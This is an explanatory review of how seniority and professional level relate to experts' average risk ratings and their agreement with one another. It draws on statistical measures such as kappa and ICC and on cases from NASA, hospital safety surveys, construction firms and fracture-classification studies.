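# Seniority and expert risk judgement: how professional level affects risk ratings and agreement among experts

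## What is being compared: seniority, risk ratings and agreement

Expert risk judgement means asking people with specialised knowledge how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, or both. Hospital committees use it before approving dangerous procedures, underwriters use it to price policies, and government advisers use it to estimate the chance of an epidemic. Each answer, given as a probability or a point on a scale, is a risk rating. There are often no measured frequencies for the harms that worry people most, so the rating depends a good deal on who gives it.

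Organisations commonly let senior people make the final decision, in the belief that experience makes judgements both more alike and more accurate. Either effect can occur without the other. A profession may teach all its members the same mistake, so that its senior members agree but are wrong. Long careers may also expose people to such different cases that senior people disagree more than trainees do.

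Agreement among senior experts affects how many of them a panel needs. If they would all give a case nearly the same rating, one will do about as well as three. If their ratings would vary widely, the result depends on which senior is asked, so it makes sense to ask several. The gain from asking several is limited, because averaging cancels the errors that raters make separately but not the ones they share, as Arbuzov (2026) shows in *Decision System Engineering*.

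### Who counts as senior

Seniority is a person's standing within a profession. Researchers measure it by years of practice, rank or reputation among colleagues, and these measures do not always identify the same people as senior.

Years of practice are the easiest measure of seniority to count. Kücking, Hübner and Busch (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, asked 481 clinicians in Germany whether each of 30 photographs of chronic wounds showed maceration, the softening of skin that stays wet too long. They split the clinicians at five years of practice, with 413 in the experienced group and 68 in the other. The clinicians averaged 19 years of practice, so the "experienced" group included both people six years into the job and people close to retirement.

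Rank is the usual measure of seniority in hospitals and universities. *Expert and competent non-expert visual cues during simulated diagnosis in intensive care* sorted 18 physicians by post, on the grounds that doctors in senior posts have worked accurately and consistently for a long time. That is plausible, though promotion also depends on vacancies, research output and interest in administration. Who counts as senior also depends on the institution. In *Exposía* (2026), a study of grading in academic writing, the "senior instructors" were four doctoral researchers and a postdoc. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), the expert panel that rated research ideas had no one below assistant professor and included 12 holders of endowed chairs.

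Peer recognition is harder to collect, but Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) measured it directly in *Expert Status and Performance*. In six workshops on subjects such as biosecurity, public health and ecology, 123 experts introduced themselves briefly, then privately scored themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well each would answer factual questions in the field. The scores correlated with years of experience in every workshop (0.49 to 0.84), but much less reliably with publications (−0.12 to 0.59) and formal qualifications. Peer regard therefore partly reflects length of experience. It was a weak guide to who then answered the questions best. Professional title made no clear difference to performance either among the 76 participants in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*.

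Specialism is a separate attribute. A specialist is someone whose training and work lie in the subject being judged, whatever their rank, so a newly certified wound nurse is a specialist in wounds and a surgeon with thirty years' experience may not be. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also require an "expert" to show superior performance that they can reproduce, though they note that some definitions rely on nominations by peers instead. Kücking and colleagues recorded years of experience and specialism separately, and found that agreement differed more by specialism. On their agreement measure (kappa, explained below, where higher means more agreement), clinicians with more than five years' experience scored 0.411, against 0.296 for the rest. Clinicians with a formal qualification relevant to wounds scored 0.531, against 0.277 for those without one. Job titles alone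 would not have shown these two differences separately.

### Three questions about the same ratings

A researcher who has ratings from two professional levels can ask three separate questions: whether one level gives higher ratings on average, whether people at the same level give similar ratings to the same case (within-group agreement), and whether the two levels' ratings match case by case (cross-level agreement).

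Discussions of expert judgement can easily confuse average ratings with agreement. If seniors rate a risk lower than juniors do on average, the seniors may still all give the same rating or differ widely among themselves. Seniors and juniors can also have the same average rating while disagreeing about every case, because the cases that seniors rate higher can offset those they rate lower.

### Spread, bias and noise

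Spread is the variance of different people's ratings of one case. If three people rate a project 2, 2 and 1, the mean is 1.67, and the variance (the sum of squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the number of raters) is 0.33.

An organisation can measure how much its experts' judgements differ without knowing the right answer. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who wrote *Noise* with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, emphasises this in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*. In what the three call a noise audit, an organisation gives one realistic case to everybody who does the same job, collects their answers independently and compares them. At an insurance company, executives expected underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but they differed by about 55 percent. Sibony describes a similar exercise in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding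 the alarm on system noise*. The leaders of an investment firm asked all their analysts to value one company from the same accounts, and any two analysts differed by 44 percent on average.

Noise is the unwanted part of such variation, the part that appears between judgements that ought to be the same. Bias is the average error, in one direction, and it can be computed only when the true value is known. The two add up in a simple way:

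mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose three analysts put the chance of a dam failure at 10, 20 and 30 percent, and the right figure is 10. Their errors are 0, 10 and 20 points, so the average error, or bias, is 10 points. The errors differ from that average by −10, 0 and +10 points, and this variation is the noise. The mean squared error is 166.7, the sum of the squared bias (100) and the mean of the squared differences (66.7). If the analysts all agreed on 20 percent, the noise would disappear but the bias would still be 10 points.

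Noise can be divided further into level noise and pattern noise. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, illustrate the two with cancer doctors who outline tumours on scans before radiotherapy. Level noise is the constant difference between one judge and another, as when one doctor habitually draws larger outlines. Pattern noise is the difference that depends on the case, as when two doctors draw similar outlines for most tumours but differ on a particular subtype. Pattern noise includes occasion noise, which comes from fatigue, time pressure and anything else that would make the same doctor draw differently next week. The squares add up again: system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

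Raters can differ both in overall strictness and in how they judge particular qualities. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts scored an AI system's answers on mental health using five-point scales. One rater's scores averaged 4.19 and another's 3.64. The harsher rater also gave the highest scores for potential harm, and so was stricter whether a high score was good or bad. The gap was between 0.4 and 0.75 points on most qualities but 1.69 points on how well the answers handled boundaries and ethical disclaimers. A fixed correction for strictness would have removed the overall difference but left much of the variation between qualities.

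### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

Raw agreement flatters raters when one answer is much commoner than the other. Kappa corrects for this. For two raters sorting cases into categories,

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the share of cases on which they agree and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, if each kept using the categories at their usual rate but paid no attention to the cases. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Take two safety reviewers who each pass 90 of 100 projects and who agree on 84. By chance they would both pass 81 and both fail 1, so Pe is 0.82 and kappa is 0.02 / 0.18, or 0.11. Two other reviewers also agree on 84 projects but pass only 50 each. Their Pe is 0.50 and their kappa is 0.68. The version of the formula for many raters is Fleiss' kappa, which Kücking and colleagues used; by the customary labels their 0.277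 counts as "fair" and their 0.531 as "moderate".

For ratings on a numerical scale the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC: the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between cases. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat each rating as a sum of four parts: the overall mean, the amount by which this case truly differs from the mean, the rater's constant tilt, and a remainder. Write C for the variance of the true differences between cases, L for the variance of the tilts and P for the variance of the remainder. Then

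absolute-agreement ICC = C / (C + L + P)

consistency ICC = C / (C + P)

Kahneman calls L level noise and P pattern noise. Liljequist and colleagues call L "bias", while Arbuzov uses "bias" for everything that stays with a judge from one case to the next. Which of the two formulas to use depends on what the ratings are for. If a rule stops every project rated 4 or more, a rater's tendency to rate high or low changes decisions, so the absolute version is the right one. If the ratings are only used to rank projects for inspection, that tendency is harmless and the consistency version is enough.

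Clinical reviews such as *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* treat an ICC below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and above 0.9 as excellent. Those bands mean little unless the reader knows whether the ICC describes one rater or the average of several. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), four school-counselling experts rated the same 24 sessions. The same ratings gave an ICC of 0.53 for a single expert and 0.82 for the average of the four. By a standard formula, the average of m raters has reliability m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r), where r is the single-rater ICC.

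### Low spread without agreement

These measures can give opposite results, as in an invented example where three seniors and three juniors rate the risk of four projects from 1 to 5.

| Rater | Project A | Project B | Project C | Project D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Senior 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Senior 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Junior 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Junior 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
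| Junior 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The seniors' ratings of each project have a variance of 0.33. The juniors' ratings have a variance of 0 for projects A and D and 0.33 for B and C, an average of 0.17. Judged by spread alone, the juniors seem to agree more, since their average variance is half the seniors'.

| Measure | Seniors | Juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Average spread | 0.33 | 0.17 |
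| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.83 | −0.20 |
| Consistency ICC | 1.00 | −0.17 |

The ICC reverses the order. For the seniors, C is 1.67, L is 0.33 and P is 0, so the ICC is 1.67 / 2.00 = 0.83. All their noise is level noise, because the third senior rates every project one point lower than the others do but ranks the projects the same way. The juniors hardly separate the projects. Their project averages are 3, 3.33, 3.33 and 3, which is less variation than random scatter among three raters would normally produce, so the estimate of C falls just below zero, at −0.028. With L also at −0.028 and P at 0.194, the ICC is −0.20. A true variance cannot be negative, and Liljequist and colleagues regard a negative ICC as an unlucky estimate, which is more likely in small samples. The −0.20 is best read as no sign that the juniors share a view about which projects are riskier.

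In the same table, the three questions have different answers. Seniors and juniors both give an average rating of 3.17, so a study that compared only means would find that seniority makes no difference. But the two groups' averages for each project are one point apart on average, and the correlation between them across the four projects is exactly zero.

None of this shows which group is more accurate. If the true ratings are 2, 3, 4 and 5, the seniors' mean squared error is 0.33 and the juniors' is 1.5. If all four true ratings are 3, the seniors have agreed on a ranking of equally risky projects, and their error is 1.5, compared with 0.17 for the juniors.

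Published data also show that raters can give similar scores and still have low agreement coefficients. In another part of the German counselling study, experienced assessors with a long-shared rating practice came within one point of each other 94% of the time. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was only 0.24 because the six sessions they all rated were too alike. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rating the quality of research analyses differed by 0.67 points on average and had an ICC of −0.15.

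Raters can give similar ratings and still have a low ICC if the cases differ little, and risk ratings are especially prone to this because most of the risks on any list are small. In *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security Risk Assessments*, Karlzén, Bengtsson and Hallberg had 14 researchers rate 23 threats to a fictional financial company. For probability, 79% of the ratings fell in the bottom two categories, which covered 0 to 5 percent a year. Yet the confidence interval for a single rater's absolute-agreement ICC was 0.04 to 0.23 when the threats were described in ordinary prose, compared with 0.22 to 0.55 for severity. The raters agreed that the threats were unlikely but barely agreed on which were more likely than others. When comparing seniors and juniors, it is therefore worth reporting both the spread of ratings and the ICC, using cases that differ enough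 for the ICC to be informative.

### Where comparisons between levels go wrong

Researchers who want to know how well juniors judge often have only the seniors' opinions to compare them with. Speed and Metwally's *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) is an example. A Delphi study is a structured survey in which a panel rates statements independently, usually over several rounds, to find out where experts agree. This one ran a single round and gave the panel an AI model's summary of the evidence. In the part on strength training, six senior experts and eight less experienced practitioners rated 159 statements about programme design. The seniors had substantial practical experience, including direct responsibility for programmes, while the others held relevant qualifications but had less of that responsibility.

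The seniors chose 4 or 5 on the five-point scale in 82% of their ratings. The less experienced group chose 3 in 38% of its ratings, and several members chose 1 or 2 for statements that the seniors strongly endorsed. Speed and Metwally counted 65% of this group's ratings as agreeing in direction with the seniors' and 38% of its written justifications as following the seniors' reasoning. They concluded that including less experienced people would risk distorting the result.

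The data show only that the two groups rated differently. Nobody checked whether athletes do better on programmes that follow the seniors' advice. A 3 on this scale means neutral or unsure, which may reflect ignorance or may be a fair response to a statement that holds only under some conditions. The 82% does not by itself measure agreement, because it pools all the statements, and a panel that endorses nearly every statement will produce a high figure, much as the invented juniors did with their row of 3s. A number of the less experienced participants gave reasons that contradicted their own ratings. That was a better basis for doubting them than how far their ratings were from the senior panel's, because it is a fault whether or not the seniors were right.

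The wound study has a milder version of this problem. The researchers chose 30 images on which five specialists had agreed unanimously, and treated their verdict as correct. Those specialists held a certificate from a German wound-care association, and the study counted nurses with the same certificate as "qualified". Qualified clinicians scored 85% and the others 73%, but part of that gap may come from shared training in what to call maceration. The best remedy is to judge ratings against an independent outcome. Without one, researchers can leave out each senior in turn and compare both that senior and every junior with the remaining seniors, so that no senior gets credit for agreeing with a consensus that includes their own vote.

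Senior groups are also small, because senior people are scarce and busy. The "experts" among Karlzén's 14 raters were the three who rated their own expertise highest. With the more structured threat descriptions, their single-rater ICC for severity had a confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.81, against 0.14 to 0.45 for the other eleven. The authors urge care in reading this result. Replacing one of the three experts could have changed it. In the invented example, removing the third senior would raise the seniors' ICC from 0.83 to 1.

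Unequal group sizes also distort comparisons of group averages. The research-ideas study had 48 experts and 174 juniors, and each idea received about 3 expert ratings and 21 junior ones. If a single rating were equally reliable in both groups, with an ICC of 0.3, the formula for averages would give a reliability of 0.58 for the expert mean and 0.90 for the junior mean. The junior mean would be more reliable only because it averages more ratings. Repeatedly drawing random samples from the larger group, each the size of the smaller group, and comparing those with the smaller group avoids this problem.

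Seniority is confounded with other factors. Older clinicians tend to be more experienced, and in the wound study the over-40s and the people with more than five years' practice had the same kappa, 0.411, so it is unclear from those figures alone whether age or practice is responsible. Seniors may also cluster in one region or type of hospital, where the effect of local rules can be mistaken for the effect of experience. They may also have worked under different instructions. In *Exposía*, junior instructors did most of the grading during the semester, when graders were told to resolve doubts in the student's favour because real marks were at stake. Senior instructors did most of the regrading after the course had ended. Any difference in strictness between the levels in that study could come from the instruction.

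Senior professionals are also a selected group, since some of the people who began alongside them left. *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs* (2013) studies people who review products online, using the kind of long records that studies of professionals usually lack. Reviewers' ratings of the same product varied less as they gained experience, which suggests that experience produces agreement. However, the reviewers who never became experts had moved through the early stages much more slowly than those who did. If the two groups also differed in taste, some of the convergence would come from who stayed, and a survey of today's juniors and seniors could not separate that from the effect of experience. Separating them would require ratings from the same people early and late in their careers, including the people who left.

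## How average risk ratings differ by professional level

NASA's engineers and managers differed widely in how they rated the risk of shuttle flight. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

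In a lecture about the investigation, Feynman (1987) described collecting some of these figures at NASA's Marshall centre. He asked three engineers and a middle manager, Lovingood, to write down the chance that the main engines would make a flight fail. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote "Cannot quantify". When questioned, he said he was 100 percent confident, "minus epsilon", and finally put epsilon at 1 in 100,000.

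Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges so that ground control could destroy it if it fell towards a city. He had counted nearly 2,900 past launches of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. After allowing for the early faults of new designs and for special care in inspection, Feynman thought a rate slightly better than 1 in 100 might be possible and 1 in 1,000 probably was not. The later record favours the engineers, since NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the true chance had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the probability of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

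The case is weaker evidence about rank than its fame suggests. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the main engines, put the chance of engine failure at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at Marshall put it at 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who consulted for NASA put it at 1 or 2 in 100. The Rocketdyne and Marshall estimates differed by a factor of 33, and in ratio terms Rocketdyne's engineers were closer to NASA's managers than to Marshall's engineers.

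The managers may also have been stating a target rather than a forecast, in which case their figure could differ greatly from the engineers' without anyone having misjudged the engine. A NASA document described the probability of success for a crewed vehicle as "necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman asked whether that meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. Among the people responsible for the shuttle's computers, however, he found that engineers and managers communicated well and kept to their safety criteria. The episode shows that two levels of one organisation can hold very different estimates of the same risk, but one manager's answer cannot show that promotion lowers risk ratings in general.

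### Managers and frontline staff in hospitals

Hospital surveys provide much larger samples, with thousands of people at different levels judging the same workplaces. Many hospitals ask their staff about safety climate, meaning how they perceive the handling of safety, such as whether they can admit mistakes or whether managers provide enough resources. The answers are not risk ratings in the strict sense, because staff don't estimate probability or severity.

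Singer, Falwell and colleagues (2008), in *Patient Safety Climate in US hospitals*, surveyed a random sample of 18,361 staff at 92 hospitals. They measured the share of "problematic" answers, meaning those that pointed to a poor safety climate. The US government's health research agency, AHRQ, part-funded the work and published the main figures in *Perception of patient safety climate in hospitals varies by management level*.

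| Problematic answers (%) | Senior managers | Frontline staff |
|---|---|---|
| All staff, all questions | 12.4 | 17.6 |
| Nurses, all questions | 11.5 | 19.1 |
| Physicians, all questions | 16.1 | 17.0 |
| Fear of blame or punishment | 18.8 | 33.8 |
| Safety norms on the unit | 5.5 | 10.3 |

Supervisors' answers were 3.1 points more problematic than those of senior managers, and frontline workers' were 4.8 points more problematic, so supervisors were closer to the frontline than to the top. About 30 percent of respondents said they had encountered at least one instance of unsafe care, and that figure barely changed with level, even though the levels judged the climate differently. Hospitals with the widest gap between senior managers and frontline workers tended to have the worst climate overall.

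Surveys years later found the same pattern. *Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey 2.0* (Hare, Tapia and colleagues, 2022) compiled answers from more than 200,000 staff at 400 US hospitals. Eighty percent of managers and other leaders rated patient safety in their unit as excellent or very good, compared with 59 percent of nurses. Press Ganey, a staff survey company, polled over a million health workers in 2023. *How 13 roles rate their hospitals safety culture*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports average ratings of 4.53 out of 5 for senior management, 4.21 for other managers and 4.03 for physicians.

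The gap is smaller in some places, and on some questions it reverses. Glarcher, Kaiser and colleagues (2022) found a small but significant difference for those in managerial posts among 713 Austrian nurses and midwives in *Safety climate in hospitals*. *Survey on patient safety climate in public hospitals in China* reports slightly fewer problematic answers from managers overall, but more on psychological safety (whether people feel free to speak up), where 11.4 percent of managers' answers were problematic, against 7.0 percent of physicians' and 6.5 percent of nurses'.

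Years of service have much less effect than rank. In the US data, 71 percent of staff in their first year on a unit gave it one of the top two ratings, compared with 64 percent of those who had been there one to five years. *Exploring demographic and organisational variations in patient safety culture* (Skaar, Leonardsen and colleagues, 2026) reports both rank and years of experience for 217 operating-theatre staff in Norway. People with leadership responsibilities were more positive on three of ten aspects of safety and on one of the three outcome questions. Years of experience mattered for only one aspect, the unit's response to errors, where each extra year raised the odds of a more positive answer by about 1 percent. Fewer than one in five invited staff took part, and the researchers did not correct for having run many tests, so the details are tentative.

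### Construction managers, site workers and years on the job

Construction studies also compare managers with the workers who do the most dangerous tasks, but their results are mixed. *Perceptions of Safety Among Construction Professionals*, a university thesis, compared 31 managers with 87 field workers. The managers viewed the workers' safety significantly more positively on all three measures. Feng and colleagues, however, found that managers tended to perceive more risk than workers did.

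*The Discrepancy of Risk Perception Between Workers and Managers* (2025), which cites Feng's result in its literature review, describes an experiment with staff of two Chinese construction companies. Participants rated the riskiness of hazards in photographs from 1 to 5. A rating counted as correct if it matched the rounded average of a 40-person panel. Managers rated faster and, in a separate task, spotted more of the hazards, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often their ratings were correct. Only 28 workers and 16 managers provided usable data for the rating task, so a modest difference could easily have gone undetected. The panel also included ten company managers and ten safety patrol staff, so a correct rating partly reflected agreement with management.

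In *Perception of risk in construction*, Trillo-Cabello, Carrillo-Castrillo and Rubio-Romero showed 82 construction safety coordinators in Spain photographs of 30 building activities and asked them to rate the likelihood and severity of an accident on five-point scales. They expected older coordinators to see more risk and those with more projects to see less, but the likelihood ratings showed the opposite. With other characteristics held constant, coordinators under 35 rated accidents 0.74 points more likely than those over 55 did. Coordinators with more than 25 projects rated them 0.43 points more likely than those with fewer than ten.

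Ratings did not rise or fall steadily with years since qualifying. People who had qualified 10 to 15 years earlier gave likelihood ratings 0.47 points below those of the newest group, while people who had qualified more than 15 years earlier gave about the same ratings as the newest. Whether senior people saw more risk therefore depended on whether seniority was measured by age, projects or years since qualifying. The age result is the least certain, since only 11 of the 82 people were over 55.

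### Experts against novices

Comparisons between experts and people with no training in the subject should show most clearly whether expertise consistently raises or lowers risk ratings, because the difference in knowledge is about as large as it can be. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine empirical studies that had made this comparison and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts and lay people differed in social and demographic characteristics that correlate with risk judgements, so the studies could not isolate the effect of expertise. Particular groups of experts may still differ from the public, as AI experts do on some risks of AI.

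Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, asked underwriters and university students how likely people are to die of various conditions, and how likely people who already have each condition are to die of it. The one earlier study to check such judgements against real death rates used 15 experts from different fields. Underwriters are a more uniform group, and judging such risks is close to their daily work.

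The underwriters did better on a number of measures, but the differences were small, and both groups made the same kinds of error. They ranked the conditions well, but they overestimated the chances of dying and underestimated how much more deadly one condition is than another. For example, if one condition kills 1 person in 1,000 and another kills 1 in 100,000, someone who answers 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000 has the order right but has exaggerated both risks and shrunk the ratio between them from 100 to 10. Getting the order right would be enough for a panel that only has to rank hazards, but an insurer setting a price also needs to know the size of the risks.

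Experience of a particular risk may matter more than general expertise. Murakami, Tsunoda and Campos (2022), in *Analyzing and Calibrating Risk Assessment by Software Developers*, surveyed 69 professionals with an average of 18 years in the job. Respondents rated from 1 to 10 how strongly each of two problems affects the success of a software project, and said how often they had encountered it. For failure to win the users' commitment, the average rating was 6.4 among those who had rarely encountered the problem, 7.7 among those who had encountered it occasionally and 8.6 among those who had encountered it often. For poor staffing, the averages were 8.4, 8.3 and 8.0, with no significant difference, though only five respondents had rarely encountered that problem. Years of experience had a correlation of 0.16 with the ratings.

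### Why the averages differ

In these comparisons, risk ratings do not consistently rise or fall with professional level. Managers at NASA and in most hospital surveys saw less danger than the people below them, and experienced biosecurity reviewers rated projects about 0.6 points lower than students did. Spanish coordinators with many projects saw more danger than beginners, while construction managers saw more danger than their workers in some comparisons and less in others.

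Knowing the base rate, meaning how often a harm occurs across many similar cases, should pull ratings towards the true frequency. That lowers ratings where novices exaggerate the risk and raises them where people are complacent. The underwriters had this advantage in principle but gained little from it. At NASA, the base rate supported a higher risk rating, and Ullian used it. Officials set the launch record aside, arguing that those rockets had carried no crew.

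Familiarity with a hazard can also raise or lower risk ratings, perhaps depending on how earlier encounters ended. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on several flights without causing a loss, and officials came to treat each safe return as evidence that the next flight would be safe. Feynman compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. Among the Spanish coordinators and the software developers, however, those with more exposure gave higher ratings. Hazards that never lead to harm may come to look tolerable, while a project that has gone badly makes its cause look serious, but this is a guess because neither study recorded how the encounters ended. The developers' ratings could also have come before the exposure, since people who already think a problem is serious are more likely to notice it.

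Distance from daily operations is the explanation with the most data behind it. AHRQ reports the researchers' suggestion that senior physicians see the hospital much as frontline physicians do because most of them still treat patients, whereas other managers, including nurses, typically stop caring for patients when they are promoted. That would explain why the gap was 7.6 points among nurses but only 0.9 among physicians. Similarly, in the 2022 survey, 75 percent of staff without direct patient contact gave their unit one of the top two safety ratings, compared with 64 percent of those with it.

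Managers still hear about problems despite their distance from frontline work. Hare and colleagues found that 64 percent of managers and leaders had reported at least one safety event in the past year, the highest share of any staff group, though some may have been filing reports for their teams. Managers probably lose touch with ordinary conditions, such as how rushed a shift is or how risky it feels to admit a mistake.

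Responsibility for costs and schedules gives people a reason to see less risk. Lund, a manager at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, changed his mind about launching Challenger after a more senior Thiokol executive, Jerald Mason, told him to put on his "management hat" instead of his "engineering hat", though his knowledge of the seals had not changed. Feynman's theory was that NASA's management had deteriorated after the Moon landings because the agency now had to persuade Congress to keep it going, but he admitted that many people had told him this was wrong. Such pressure could also explain Rocketdyne's figure, since its engineers were judging their own company's product. But cost pressure does not always grow with rank. According to the paper on the Chinese experiment, site workers gain by taking risks to finish quickly, while managers' performance depends on safe construction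 as well as efficient completion.

Being accountable for missed risks should raise ratings, because raters seldom get into trouble for warning of a harm that never happens. Ullian, who would have been held accountable if a shuttle had fallen on a city, gave one of the higher estimates. The hospital figures are also consistent with this explanation, since frontline staff feared blame much more than senior managers did and viewed safety more negatively. But the questionnaire counted fear of blame as one of the problems, so the survey cannot show that it caused the others. None of these studies varied accountability while keeping everything else the same, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

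People also tend to favour their own work, and the surveys ask managers to judge conditions they are responsible for. In *Are Construction Managers from Mars and Workers from Venus?*, Namian, Tafazzoli and colleagues (2022) had 133 US construction professionals, both managers and workers, score themselves and the other group on safety knowledge, commitment, performance and communication. The scores differed significantly in 26 of 33 areas, and each group scored itself higher in all four categories. Hospital executives may likewise rate their hospital's safety climate favourably because they are responsible for it. This would explain a gap in safety-climate scores without implying that executives and nurses would rate a hazard differently if neither group managed it.

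### Rank or specialism

In many of these comparisons, people of different rank also have different specialisms. The managers in the Chinese experiment were full-time project and safety managers with more schooling and safety training than the workers, and the authors say their result reflects all these differences together. Lovingood's case separates rank from specialism better, but it is only one case. He told Feynman that managers and engineers at Marshall did not differ over the engines because he had trained as an engineer himself, then gave a figure 500 times lower than the engineers'.

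Where researchers recorded profession as well as rank, profession often mattered about as much. In the Norwegian operating theatres, unit leaders and administrators had about ten times the odds of surgeons, and about four times the odds of nurse anaesthetists, of giving a better overall safety rating. Nurse anaesthetists therefore had about 2.5 times the odds of surgeons. These ratios are rough because the sample included only 20 surgeons and 19 unit leaders. Nelson, Stone and colleagues (2011), in *Patient Safety Climate*, compared two posts across 149 Californian hospitals and found that infection specialists rated senior managers' engagement with safety slightly higher than quality directors did (21.4 against 20.4).

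The effect of specialism also varies in direction. Among the Spanish coordinators, engineers rated accidents 0.43 points less severe than technical architects did, a difference as large as that between veterans' and beginners' likelihood ratings. Zhao and colleagues, cited in the Chinese paper, found that architects perceived lower risks than engineers. A hospital or building firm that wants to know whether its senior staff rate risks higher or lower than its juniors would have to compare people from the same specialism on the same cases.

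Even then it would have explained only part of the variation. Trillo-Cabello and colleagues measured mostly level noise, which is each coordinator's tendency to rate accidents as more or less likely than colleagues do. The variance between coordinators in likelihood ratings was 0.440 before the researchers accounted for any characteristics. It fell to 0.335, about three quarters of that, after they accounted for gender, age, degree, years qualified and number of projects.

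## Shared rules and training: where agreement rises with seniority

Average risk ratings do not consistently rise or fall with rank or experience. But where a profession has written down its categories and teaches everyone to use them, senior people usually agree more than trainees do on how to classify the same cases. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, because researchers there can show the same X-rays or patient notes to doctors at several stages of training. Many of those doctors were classifying injuries and only some were rating a risk, so it helps to consider the two tasks separately.

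### How trainees come to draw the line where their seniors do

Doctors commonly sort children's wrist fractures into four types. In a buckle fracture, the bone has crumpled on one side, but its outer layer is unbroken on the opposite, stretched side. In a greenstick fracture, the outer layer has broken only on the stretched side. A complete fracture goes through both sides, and a physeal fracture involves the growth plate. Treatment depends on the type because a buckle fracture is stable and needs no follow-up, while a greenstick fracture often bends further in the cast.

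A trainee first learns these definitions as rules. Davis and Solomon (1989), in *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting*, describe the psychologist John Anderson's account of how skill then develops. The learner starts with facts and rules from courses, manuals and checklists, and applies them slowly by general reasoning. With practice and correction, the learner drops early mistakes and builds routines specific to the task. Eventually the routines become fast and automatic, and the learner finds it harder to explain the steps.

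Written definitions still leave borderline cases open. An X-ray may show a faint line on the stretched side of the bone that one doctor takes for a break and another for a shadow. When a supervisor tells a trainee which it is, the trainee slightly adjusts how clear a line must be to count as a break. After enough of these corrections, the trainees in a department use about the same threshold as their supervisors.

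An invented example shows how much closer thresholds can raise agreement. Suppose the visible signs of a break run from 0 to 10, and cases fall evenly along that range. One doctor calls a fracture greenstick from 3 upwards and another only from 6 upwards. They disagree on 30 percent of cases, and their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.44. If discussion moves their thresholds to 4 and 5, they disagree on 10 percent of cases and kappa rises to 0.80. Higher agreement doesn't mean the thresholds are good, since two doctors who both used 9 would agree perfectly even if bones began to slip at 4.

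### Four hospital studies

Of the four studies below, only *Using Clinical Vignettes to Evaluate VTE Protocol Adherence* (Todoric, Lehman and Beck, 2012) asked doctors for a risk rating in the strict sense. Trainee doctors at one US hospital read short descriptions of real admissions, added up points on a standard form and rated each patient's risk of developing a blood clot in a vein as low, moderate or high. In 2008, 15 interns (first-year trainees) and 8 senior residents rated 21 cases. In 2010, after the hospital had made the form compulsory, 14 interns and 22 senior residents rated 15 new cases.

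The other three studies involved classification. Kjelle, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Quality of referrals and adherence to guidelines for adult patients*, had three consultant radiologists and three residents in Norway read 283 requests for head scans after an injury and decide whether each scan was justified. Win, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Trochanteric Fractures*, showed 50 X-rays of broken hips to 10 traumatologists and 12 residents in Brazil, who called each fracture stable or unstable. Randsborg and Sivertsen (2012), in *Classification of distal radius fractures in children*, had 12 doctors at a Norwegian hospital sort 105 wrist fractures into the four types described above.

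| Study | Task | Kind of judgement | Agreement within each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todoric and colleagues, 2008 cases | Clot risk | Risk rating | Interns 0.47, senior residents 0.61 |
| Todoric and colleagues, 2010 cases | Clot risk | Risk rating | First year 0.45, second year 0.50, later years 0.54 |
| Kjelle and colleagues | Is a head scan justified? | Classification | Residents 0.43, consultants 0.70 |
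| Win and colleagues | Stable or unstable hip fracture | Classification | First and second year 0.147, third year 0.235, traumatologists 0.388 |
| Randsborg and Sivertsen, first reading | Type of wrist fracture | Classification | Junior registrars 0.59, senior registrars 0.63, consultants 0.66 |

Agreement rises with level in every row. The figures are kappas except for the head scans, which use Gwet's coefficient, a similar measure that works better when most answers fall in one category. Comparing levels within a row is safer than comparing one row with another.

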